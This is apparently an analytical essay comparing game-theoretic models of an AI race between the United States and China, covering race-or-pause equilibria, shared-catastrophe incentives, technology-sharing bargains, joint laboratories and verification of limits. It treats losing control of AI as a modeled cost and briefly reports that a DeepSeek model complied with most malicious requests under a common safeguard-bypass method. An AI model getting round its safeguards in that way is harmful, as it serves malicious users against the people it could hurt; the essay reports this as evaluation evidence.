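If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect on a state's odds as adding 0.15 to its capability. A safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*. Let *s* be 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses, and let *s*′ be the same for its rival. The state's expected payoff is

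chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + chance of losing × [*s*′ × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′) × *C*].

If the states are level, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

| Payoff to a state | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
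| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1 and a stag hunt when *C* is 4. When *C* is 10, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

The appendix to the paper gives the exact boundaries. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, let *s* now stand for 0.85, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state pauses too when

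*C* > [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, the state pauses when

*C* > [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

With the values above, *B* is 1.5 and the conditions become *C* > 5.18 × (1 − *P*) − 1 and *C* > 19.73 × (1 − *P*) − 1. When the states are level, *P* is one half and the boundaries for *C* are 1.59 and 8.86. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it has an 88 percent chance of winning and its rival has a 12 percent chance, so each state has its own pair of boundaries. The table compares the equilibria.

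| Cost of losing control (*C*) | States are level | Leader is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Leader pauses, trailing state races |
| 1.59 to 3.56 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, trailing state races |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes "worlds". In Preemption, both states race (the name refers to getting there first, not to an attack). In Safe Harmony, both pause. Trust is the stag hunt, in which it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. In Subversion, a cautious leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it.

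Level states may therefore keep racing until disaster is almost nine times as bad as victory is good. When one state leads by 0.2, a mutual race is stable only while *C* is below 1.35. But when *C* is between 1.59 and 3.56, level states can also agree to pause, whereas a trailing state would break the same agreement because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

These boundaries are very sensitive to σ. If σ doubles to 0.2, a mutual race between equally capable states stops being stable at a *C* of 2.16 instead of 8.86. If σ falls to 0.05, the race stays stable until *C* is about 53. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it, and σ controls how reliably the more capable state wins. Near-parity is most dangerous when σ is small, because a tiny advantage would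 then settle the race.

The 15 percent figure draws on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the model, the figure also determines how much speed a state gains by cutting corners. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk, the gain in speed would be a third as large, and the upper boundary for level states would fall to 5.16. A race with lower risks but the same gain in speed would be harder to stop.

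Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume because governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the first international AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This is weak evidence about what governments will give up, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and governments give up far less by attending a summit than by pausing.

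The model also leaves out attacks, and a mutual pause as it defines one would not remove the motive to attack. One side still wins after the pause, although more safely. A trailing state that is behind by 0.2 would still have an 88 percent chance of losing a winner-take-all contest.

### How a shared disaster can drop out of the calculation

The finance scholar David Tan reached a darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his timing game, two states are developing AGI and the first to deploy it ends the race. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the states divide a prize *V*, with a share *S* for the second state and the rest for the first. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*. Deployment also costs the first state *I*. The payoffs are

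first: (1 − *S*) × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

second: *S* × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π) × *D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better when

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*) × π],

however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] / [(1 − *S*) × π].

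Tan's "suicide region" lies between these two values of *V*. Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), π is 80 percent, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. The region then covers prizes from 10 to 35. If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to 260, so a worse disaster enlarges the region. The table shows the payoffs for a prize of 20.

| Loss from a disaster (*D*) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Neither deploys |
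|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 0 |

Going first is better by 8 in both rows. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan gives the example of a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. No company would sell it in a normal market, but a state might build it if its rival would otherwise build it and win.

The cancellation requires the disaster to be equally bad for both states and equally likely whichever of them deploys. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival go first is then worth −30 when *D* is 100 and −300 when *D* is 1,000, and the advantage of going first rises from 8 to 18 in the first case and to 108 in the second. Tan calls the increase a "saviour premium". Because this premium grows with *D*, the governments most afraid of a disaster may race hardest.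 By the same formula, a state that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have a reason to hold back.

Tan compares going first with going second at the same moment, as if the rival would deploy at once whenever a state waited. That is plausible when the two are level, but a rival a year behind can't deploy at once. Suppose a year of research would raise the chance of a safe AGI from 80 to 90 percent. If the leader waited and let its rival win, it would get −10 or −100, which is better than the −12 or −192 it would get by deploying today. It could do better still by spending most of the year on safety and deploying just before its rival, for a payoff of about 0 or −90. The risk of disaster therefore cancels out of Tan's comparison most completely when the race is close.

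Tan accepts a version of this. If the leader had reliable evidence that its rival was far behind, it could ignore the competition for a while and put safety first. But he expects the danger to return near the end of the race, when a trailing state that sees the leader about to finish may launch an unsafe AGI of its own. He proposes making the payoffs less alike, either by penalizing only the state that deploys an untested system or by guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. The full penalty would be twice *D*, which he admits is more than any state could post in advance.

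### Will the rival go ahead anyway?

Katzke and Futerman make much the same assumptions as Tan, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. They conclude that a race would endanger even the winner. A rival might attack the leading state before it finished. If the leading state did finish, an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its makers, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge enormous power over their own country, which in the United States could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

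They illustrate the result with a game in which a state gets 10 if neither side races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. This is another stag hunt. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will too, so even poor verification might be enough. The figure is low because they assume that mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome. In RAND's payoff tables, where the differences were smaller, the required confidence was two-thirds.

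Katzke and Futerman disagree with Tan mainly about what the rival will do if a state holds back. Both papers describe races that leave everyone worse off. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun, while Katzke and Futerman treat it as a choice the rival would change if it felt safe. Let ρ be the chance that the rival deploys if the state holds back, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. With Tan's numbers from the table, holding back is then worth −20ρ when *D* is 100 and −200ρ when *D* is 1,000.

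| Loss from a disaster (*D*) | Payoff from deploying first | The state deploys if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | 60% |
| 1,000 | −192 | 96% |

The size of the disaster now matters again, and a larger disaster makes restraint easier. Its size is irrelevant only if the rival is certain to go ahead.

An example from *The Manhattan Trap* has the same structure. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, it would refrain. A government can therefore share all of Katzke and Futerman's fears and still race, if it thinks its rival is likely enough to build a superintelligence.

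Such pessimism is not always justified. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster hurts both firms equally, as in Tan's, but the firms do not race forever in any equilibrium if the risk eventually exceeds the gain from advancing, both are known to be rational, and each sees at once when the other stops. Once the risk exceeds the gain, a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too. A higher risk makes both stop earlier. But racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. Tan's result therefore fits a state whose restraint would not affect its rival, perhaps because the rival cannot see it.

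### Could the trailing state pause first?

*Pause from behind*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that the trailing state should pause first, whereas most proposals for restraint call for the leader to slow down. If the trailing state is going to lose anyway, it may as well lose to a leader with time to make its AI safe. The leader can then pause too, because no rival is trying to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues assume the states choose at the same time, but their formulas can also test this idea. The table gives the payoffs, leader's first, when the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is 1.

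| | Trailing state pauses | Trailing state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.26 |
| **Leader races** | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.60, −0.05 |

If the two states choose simultaneously, both race. The trailing state does better by racing whatever the leader does, so the leader races too and gets 0.60 instead of 0.57. Pausing first does not help the leader, because the trailing state would still race. But if the trailing state visibly pauses first, the leader's best reply is to pause too, and both do better than if they had raced. A visible first pause does not work between level states at the same *C*, because the other state would race and get 0.57 instead of 0.50.

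*Pause from behind* lists four conditions for the trailing state to prefer a pause to racing. It must have no chance of catching up at present speeds, and the leader must not be about to slow down anyway. The trailing state must also prefer living under the leader to an AI takeover, and coming second must bring no benefit worth racing for. The leader's intentions matter because, as the table shows, if the leader was going to pause anyway, the trailing state would get 0.26 by racing and only 0.12 by joining the pause.

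The leader has three conditions of its own. It must be able to see whether its rival starts again, it must be sure of staying ahead if both restart, and no new method that would let the rival catch up can appear during the pause. The last is hard to guarantee, since a trailing state could keep a few researchers working on ideas while its data centers stood idle. A note added to *Pause from behind* in May 2026 withdrew most of the argument, on the grounds that AI progress might not be smooth enough for the plan and that a short pause would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

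The essay also gives the trailing state no option to attack. This is a serious omission, because a state with no hope of catching up and nothing to gain from second place also has the strongest motive for sabotage. It would pause only if it expected the winner to treat it tolerably or had no attack likely to work.

### The case for a commanding lead

If close races are dangerous, the leader might make everyone safer by extending its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. When the two countries' companies are level, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a large lead, American laboratories could take more care without losing first place.

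Anthropic also thinks it matters who leads. A government that uses AI for censorship and surveillance could use more capable systems to repress people with fewer human enforcers. Chinese laboratories have also published much less about safety, and only 3 of the 13 leading ones had released any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government center tested models using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

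A lead would also give defenders time. With early access to one of Anthropic's models, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built that model first, its government could have used it to find and exploit such flaws. Under Anthropic's plan, the most important American advances of 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, the United States would have more influence over international rules and more leverage with Beijing, including on safety. Anthropic also expects a large advantage to deter aggression.

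Anthropic considers the lead achievable because China is short of computing power. It recommends stopping chip smuggling, blocking China's access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, and preventing Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It cites a study finding that the United States could then have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the models above support much of its argument. In those models, the firm with no close rival stops sooner, the leader with a gap of 0.2 pauses at a lower *C*, and Tan's leader can wait if it has time to spare.

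Anthropic does not discuss how such a lead would affect China's incentive to attack, but the payoffs from the previous section allow a rough estimate. There, the trailing state valued victory at 100, defeat at −100 and the present balance at 0, and an attack had a 60 percent chance of restoring the balance. The next table combines these numbers with the chances of winning in Roussel and colleagues' model.

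| Size of the lead (Δ) | Trailing state's chance of winning | A mutual race is stable up to a *C* of | Trailing state's gain from attacking, before subtracting *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 4.3 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1.4 | 46 |

A larger lead makes a mutual race harder to sustain but an attack more attractive to the trailing state. If an attack costs 20, the trailing state attacks at either of the two larger gaps. If an attack costs 60, as in the earlier missile example, the trailing state never attacks. Deniable sabotage with a 20 percent chance of success and a cost of 2 would be worthwhile at both of the larger gaps, with gains of about 9 and 15, but not when the states are level.

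The deterrence that Anthropic expects would raise *k*, but mostly after the United States had gained its lead, so China would do better to act while the gap was still opening. Judging by the comparison of public models, China is only about three months behind now, but Anthropic wants to "lock in" a much longer American lead within two years and expects an advantage in computing power to compound. If the Chinese government believed this and expected the United States to use its new leverage to demand better terms, it would have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described. Katzke and Futerman noted that Amodei had earlier called for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", and thought this language gave China and Russia clear reason to worry. They also cited a war game about AI races in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

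Anthropic describes the race as an ongoing contest with no finish line. If China saw it that way and trusted its nuclear deterrent, a two-year American lead would be unwelcome but not worth a war. China might even prefer that the United States have time to be careful, rather than act recklessly because China was close behind. If missiles were China's only means of attack, a commanding lead could then be safer for both countries than a close race. But if China could secretly sabotage American models, the United States would have to use some of its lead to find and repair the damage.

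## Sharing technology with the trailing state

A leader that wants to avoid both a close race and an attack could keep its lead and share technology with the trailing state in exchange for its agreement to stop competing. Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't using it to build bombs.

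### How the bargain works

Two states build up knowledge of AI over many periods. Eventually a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but neither state knows how many discoveries that will take.

In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states, such as an accident with a new system. The leading state can then share any amount of its extra knowledge. A discovery brings a steady return from then on, which goes entirely to one state if only that state has the discovery and is split equally if both do. The first state to reach transformative AI gets a further benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

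Under the bargain, the trailing state does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same until the leader reaches transformative AI, and the leader is certain to get there first. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on. The trailing state gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

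This is a parity agreement only in a weak sense. It stops the gap from growing during the race, but the trailing state accepts that it will lose at the end.

### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager give a case with these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a state's research produces a discovery in a period | 40% |
| Chance that the leader's next discovery is transformative AI | 10% |
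| Return from each discovery, per period | 0.9 |
| Benefit of reaching transformative AI first, per period | 1 |
| Loss from coming second, per period | 4 |
| Expected harm to each state from one state's failures, per period | 0.25 |
| Value of next period relative to this one | 0.95 |

Solving the model with these numbers shows how much each state gains by keeping the bargain instead of starting a race.

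| Gap, in discoveries | Leader's gain | Trailing state's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | Trailing state races |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | Leader stops sharing |

The leader can offer to share its discoveries if the trailing state gives up the race, but both states prefer this bargain only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the trailing state has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

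Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If coming second means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, there is no gap at which both states would accept the bargain. The trailing state would accept it even when one discovery behind, for a gain of 2.5. But sharing would leave the leader 1.2 worse off at that gap, and more at larger ones, because losing the race would do it too little harm.

Whether sharing works also depends on the return from ordinary discoveries. With the other values unchanged, if each discovery brings less than about 0.33 per period, a trailing state that is hopelessly far behind stops its research even without sharing, because the return no longer justifies the work. Between 0.33 and 0.5 it would continue, but the leader is willing to share at any large gap to prevent the failures its rival would cause. At 0.9 sharing works only when the gap is middling, and at a high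 enough return it doesn't work at any gap.

The United States and China are hard to place in this table because nobody has defined a unit of AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. Something similar already happens without a treaty, because anyone can download open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A trailing state would therefore want something newer in return for giving up the race.

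### Why technology can succeed where money fails

The leader could instead pay the trailing state in cash. If it paid everything at once, the trailing state could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in installments, the gap would grow while the trailing state stood still. Suppose the trailing state would give up for good if it fell ten discoveries behind. Once the gap reached ten, the leader could stop paying without starting a race. The trailing state would foresee this and start racing at nine. The leader would then have no reason to pay at eight, and the same reasoning applies to every smaller gap, so the deal would fail from the start. This is another commitment problem, and sharing technology avoids it by keeping the trailing state close enough to resume the race.

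Money can work when discoveries come slowly, because the payments may last long enough to be worth accepting. Stafford and Trager found some cases in which only money works. Sharing technology works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

Regular payments can also last when the recipient keeps its ability to compete. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that could offer it concessions not to. The rival keeps making the concessions because the other state would start building if they stopped. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) argues that the cost of building has to be low enough to make the threat believable but high enough that the state would rather not carry it out. If the weapons would shift the balance of power too far, the rival may prefer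 to attack. A country that stops work on a bomb can start again years later against much the same obstacles, but in AI the leader may have moved out of reach by then.

The leader could also give the trailing state access to its AI over the internet without showing how it works. But the leader could switch off this access at any time, and the trailing state would have learned little that helped it race, so in this respect the arrangement is closer to cash.

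### When cheating does not pay

Stafford and Trager tested two versions of the bargain in which one state cannot see what the other is doing. In the first, the trailing state can do research in secret. If the research goes well, it may reach transformative AI first, and if it goes badly, the leader's technology still keeps it from falling further behind. But it has to pay for the research, it cannot openly use what it finds, and a failure would reveal the secret work. When transformative AI is many periods away, or failures are likely or very harmful, the trailing state does better to be honest even without inspections.

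In the second version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the trailing state cannot demand technology for each one. Instead, the leader hands over one piece of technology on a fixed schedule. This works for some parameter values, but the bargain can collapse if the leader happens to make few discoveries. The trailing state then catches up, and the leader has nothing left to give. The trailing state cannot tell whether the leader has run out or is cheating, so the race begins.

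In each version, only one of the two states is unable to observe what the other does, and neither version shows that the bargain would hold if both could cheat in secret. The bargain needs little verification partly because it requires little of the leader. The trailing state has already agreed to come second, so it loses nothing if the leader hides its progress toward transformative AI. Hidden progress would be the main concern if the agreement were meant to keep the leader from dominating.

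### The nuclear precedent

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty against spreading nuclear weapons. Many countries without such weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of these objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth offering technology, but not so close that they refused it. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) published a similar argument that a weak state can gain leverage from unfinished nuclear technology if it can also credibly promise restraint.

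About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It is uncertain how much of this is due to shared technology. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons program. Many treaty members also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, whereas China would have no such protector if it left transformative AI to the United States.

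### Would the trailing state still attack?

Stafford and Trager leave attacks and sabotage for later work, but their numbers are enough for a rough test. The table shows the trailing state's gain from attacking, before subtracting *k*, at a gap of two, where the bargain holds. It assumes that an attack has a 60 percent chance of success and that a failed attack starts an open race.

| What a successful attack does | Gain during an open race | Gain during the bargain |
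|---|---|---|
| Ends AI research in both countries | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Ends the leader's research only | 42 | 40 |

Sharing technology removes most of the trailing state's motive for an attack that would only stop the race. It barely reduces the motive for an attack that would let the trailing state win, because the shared technology is worth far less to that state than winning. If the leader could rebuild after an attack, as the estimates of delay suggest, winning by attacking would be much harder than is assumed in the table.

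### Hostile rivals and risky technology

*The IAEA Solution* treats shared technology as harmless because the leader has already tested it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives reason to doubt this, with a related model of when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned to use it safely.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In each period, it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state can deploy a given version more safely once its knowledge has moved past that version's level, and a state at level 3 can win without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. The enmity between the states, *e*, lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is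 always worse than defeat.

A simplified case shows how the trailing state decides. Suppose it is at level 1 and expects the leader to win unless it acts now. Waiting is worth −*e*. If it deploys, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses as before. It deploys if

*e* × (*w* + *d*) > *d*.

With a 10 percent chance of disaster, its choices are these:

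| Chance of winning by deploying (*w*) | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waits | Waits | Deploys |
| 30% | Waits | Deploys | Deploys |

A state takes the risk if it strongly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is behind, but not hopelessly, and can win only by cutting corners.

Helping the trailing state catch up can make both sides safer. Suppose that at level 2 it can deploy the same version with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 10 percent. If it was already willing to deploy at 10 percent, the danger falls. But a state that was waiting may start to deploy once it catches up. In the full model, two states at the same level begin deploying when *e* × (*w* + *d*) is more than twice *d*. If *w* + *d* is still 40 percent, that happens once *e* is above 0.05. The state in the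 table with *e* at 0.2 and a 30 percent chance of winning would therefore hold back while behind and deploy after catching up. Sharing technology looks wisest when the rival is hostile and capable, although a leader would be least willing to help such a rival.

Sharing safety knowledge can also backfire. In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each state's most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state has to use it before reaching the safe level. If research cuts that chance below 17 percent, both states deploy it at every earlier stage, and the overall danger rises. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until those results would reduce the risk substantially. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous versions, so even a modest improvement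 is more likely to help.

### A joint laboratory

The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would close the gap between the two states by giving both the same model, which is cheap to copy. It might merge OpenAI with the Chinese company DeepSeek under one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two countries would share control and profits equally. Both governments would put their AI funding into the laboratory, and it would hire the best researchers from each country. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

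Researchers from both countries would help build the model, so neither government could easily pass off an inferior one as the laboratory's best. Conversations between the two groups would also help keep the countries at rough parity, though a private company would regard such conversations as leaks.

In Stafford and Trager's example, narrowing the gap from two discoveries to one would break the bargain, because the trailing state would go back to racing for first place. The laboratory prevents this only if both countries get the decisive AI at the same time and neither can get it sooner elsewhere.

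To see who would join, we can use the earlier payoffs for an AI race, where winning is worth 100, losing −100 and the present balance 0. Suppose the laboratory is worth 30 to each state because it brings new medicines and economic growth without upsetting the balance. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader ahead by 0.2 has an 88 percent chance of winning an open race.

| Position of the state | Open race | Joint laboratory | Choice |
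|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 0 | 30 | Joins |
| Ahead, and expects no attack | 76 | 30 | Races |
| Ahead, and expects an attack | 0.4 | 30 | Joins |
| Ahead, with a 20% risk of a disaster that would cost it 200 | 21 | 30 | Joins |

The expected attack has a 60 percent chance of restoring the balance and does damage of 30. The last row assumes that the laboratory would avoid the disaster. A comfortable leader loses 46 by joining, so Goldstein and Salib are right that the proposal best suits evenly matched states. A leader that is well ahead has reason to join only if it faces a threat of attack or fears disaster.

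American policy is far from such a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise the two governments to limit their planned talks to shared technical risks and leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda.

### Keeping a better project at home

A state that joins the agreement could still run a secret project. Suppose the project has a chance *s* of giving that state a decisive lead, and that otherwise the rival discovers the project and the open race resumes. For evenly matched states, cheating is worth 100*s*, so it is the better choice when *s* is above 30 percent. The threshold is almost the same for a leader that joined because it feared an attack. A leader that joined only because it feared a disaster, and thinks its own secret project would be safe, would cheat if *s* were above about 12 percent.

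The laboratory makes cheating harder by taking the best people and most of the computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72 percent of computing power and China has 10 percent. The United States would therefore have to hold back more than 41 of its 72 points to have more than the laboratory, and China could not do so even by holding back everything. But a secret project can copy everything the laboratory discovers and add a few ideas of its own, and copying is as easy for a cheat as for an honest partner. A government could also send good researchers to the laboratory and keep the best ones at home.

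Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will need large, conspicuous facilities, and that each side only has to be sure about the other's very best models. The time inspectors would take to find a secret project also matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can slow down to let safety research catch up. If each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a fixed time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A joint laboratory would show each state exactly what it had to beat without revealing what the other was doing at home.

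### Does the same model mean equal power?

With computing power split 72 to 10, the United States could run about seven copies of a shared model for every one that China runs. That could be a large advantage if the copies do research, design weapons or look for weaknesses in computer networks. The roughly equal split that Goldstein and Salib propose would prevent this.

Under the proposal, the United States would give up more by sharing chips than by sharing models, because it keeps any model it shares but loses the chips it hands over. To equalize the two countries' present shares of computing power, it would have to transfer 31 percentage points, or 43 percent of what it has. It would also have to keep transferring chips, because China's own production is falling further behind. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output of computing power could drop to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028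 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Its data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

If China's share of the chips stayed in American data centers, the United States could cut it off at any time, just as it could stop a cash payment. If the chips went to China, the Chinese government would have a real guarantee against American cheating, since it could resume the race at once, but it could also use them to train a better model in secret.

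## Verified limits and promises of restraint

A parity agreement lasts only while neither state expects to gain by breakout. Let *m* be the chance that a cheater's rival catches it in time to stop it, *G* the cheater's gain if the rival misses it, and *H* the cheater's loss if the rival catches it. Both are measured against keeping the agreement, which counts as 0. Cheating is then worth (1 − *m*) × *G* − *m* × *H*, so the agreement holds when

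(1 − *m*) × *G* ≤ *m* × *H*.

Equivalently, *m* must be at least *G* / (*G* + *H*). If a successful breakout is worth 100 and the cheater loses 50 if it fails, *m* must be at least two-thirds. If the cheater loses only 10, perhaps because its rival merely complains, *m* must be at least 91 percent. *H* can be negative for a leader that would do better in an open race than under the agreement. Even perfect inspection would not keep such a leader in the agreement, because it would gain by leaving openly.

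Catching a cheater in time to stop it is harder than catching it eventually. Suppose the trailing state would need 18 months of racing to build a decisive AI and the leader is six months ahead, so the leader would need 12 months to break out. Inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project, and the trailing state needs six months to stop one after hearing of it. The inspectors must therefore find the project in its first six months, and their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. With *G* at 100 and *H* at 50, the leader cheats. Any one of the changes in the table would be enough to deter it.

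| Change | Months in which inspectors can find the project | *m* | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 47% | No |
| The leader is one month ahead, not six | 11 | 69% | Yes |
| The race has six more months to run | 12 | 72% | Yes |
| The trailing state can respond in one month, not six | 11 | 69% | Yes |

An agreement that passes this test when the two states sign it can fail later even if neither cheats. If permitted research keeps bringing decisive AI closer, inspectors have less time each year to detect a violation. The test also leaves out false alarms, which could provoke a mistaken attack.

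### Agreements built into chips

A government could find violations sooner if the chips reported them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of a report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a system in which manufacturers would seal a "guarantee processor" in with each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop the chip from doing forbidden work, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it.

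Their appendix models two states that already have such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. If either cheats, the agreement collapses into a race that ends in disaster with probability *q*. Otherwise the winner gets *V*. Defeat and disaster are both worth 0. Let *w* be the chance that the first state to cheat wins, if there is no disaster. Neither state cheats if

*V* × (1 − *q*) × *w* < 1.

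A cheater improves its chance of winning but gives up the safety of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest a *V* of no more than 1.5, because they think states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They also suggest a *q* of at least 10 percent, based partly on a survey of AI researchers.

| Value of winning (*V*) | Chance of disaster in a race (*q*) | The agreement holds if *w* is below |
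|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

When *q* is above 1 − 1/*V*, which is one-third for a *V* of 1.5, even a state certain of winning would not cheat. (The appendix prints this threshold as 1/*V*, which is correct only when *V* is 2.)

These limits on *w* imply how reliable inspectors must be. If a cheater wins whenever its rival fails to catch it in time, and has an even chance otherwise, then *w* = 1 − *m*/2, where *m* is the chance that the rival catches it in time. *m* must be at least 52 percent in the second row of the table and at least 89 percent in the third, where winning is worth somewhat more. The reliability needed therefore depends on how much each government wants to dominate the other, which inspectors cannot measure. Mediocre inspectors could be enough to make an agreement safe, but it could also be unsafe even with excellent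 ones.

The model somewhat overstates how stable agreements are because it treats defeat as no better than extinction, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If defeat were worth 0.3, the limit in the second row would fall from 74 to 68 percent. In the model, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning an open race would not join an agreement in the first place, because it values the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is 0.08 more than the agreement. It would join if the trailing state offered lasting concessions worth a little more than that difference.

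The size of a cheater's head start depends on what the chips do. If they only report violations, the other state can start using its own chips for forbidden purposes as soon as it learns of one, which keeps *w* close to one half. The resulting race would be very fast and dangerous because both states would have many chips ready. In the model, that danger helps keep both states in the agreement.

Chips that enforce rules prevent most cheating, but a state that finds a way around the rules can race while its rival's chips remain restricted. If this advantage gives it a 90 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.22, so it cheats. Tampering with chips one at a time would be slow, but a software flaw might let a state bypass the rules on many at once. Aarne and Petrie thought the fear of such a flaw might keep states from signing.

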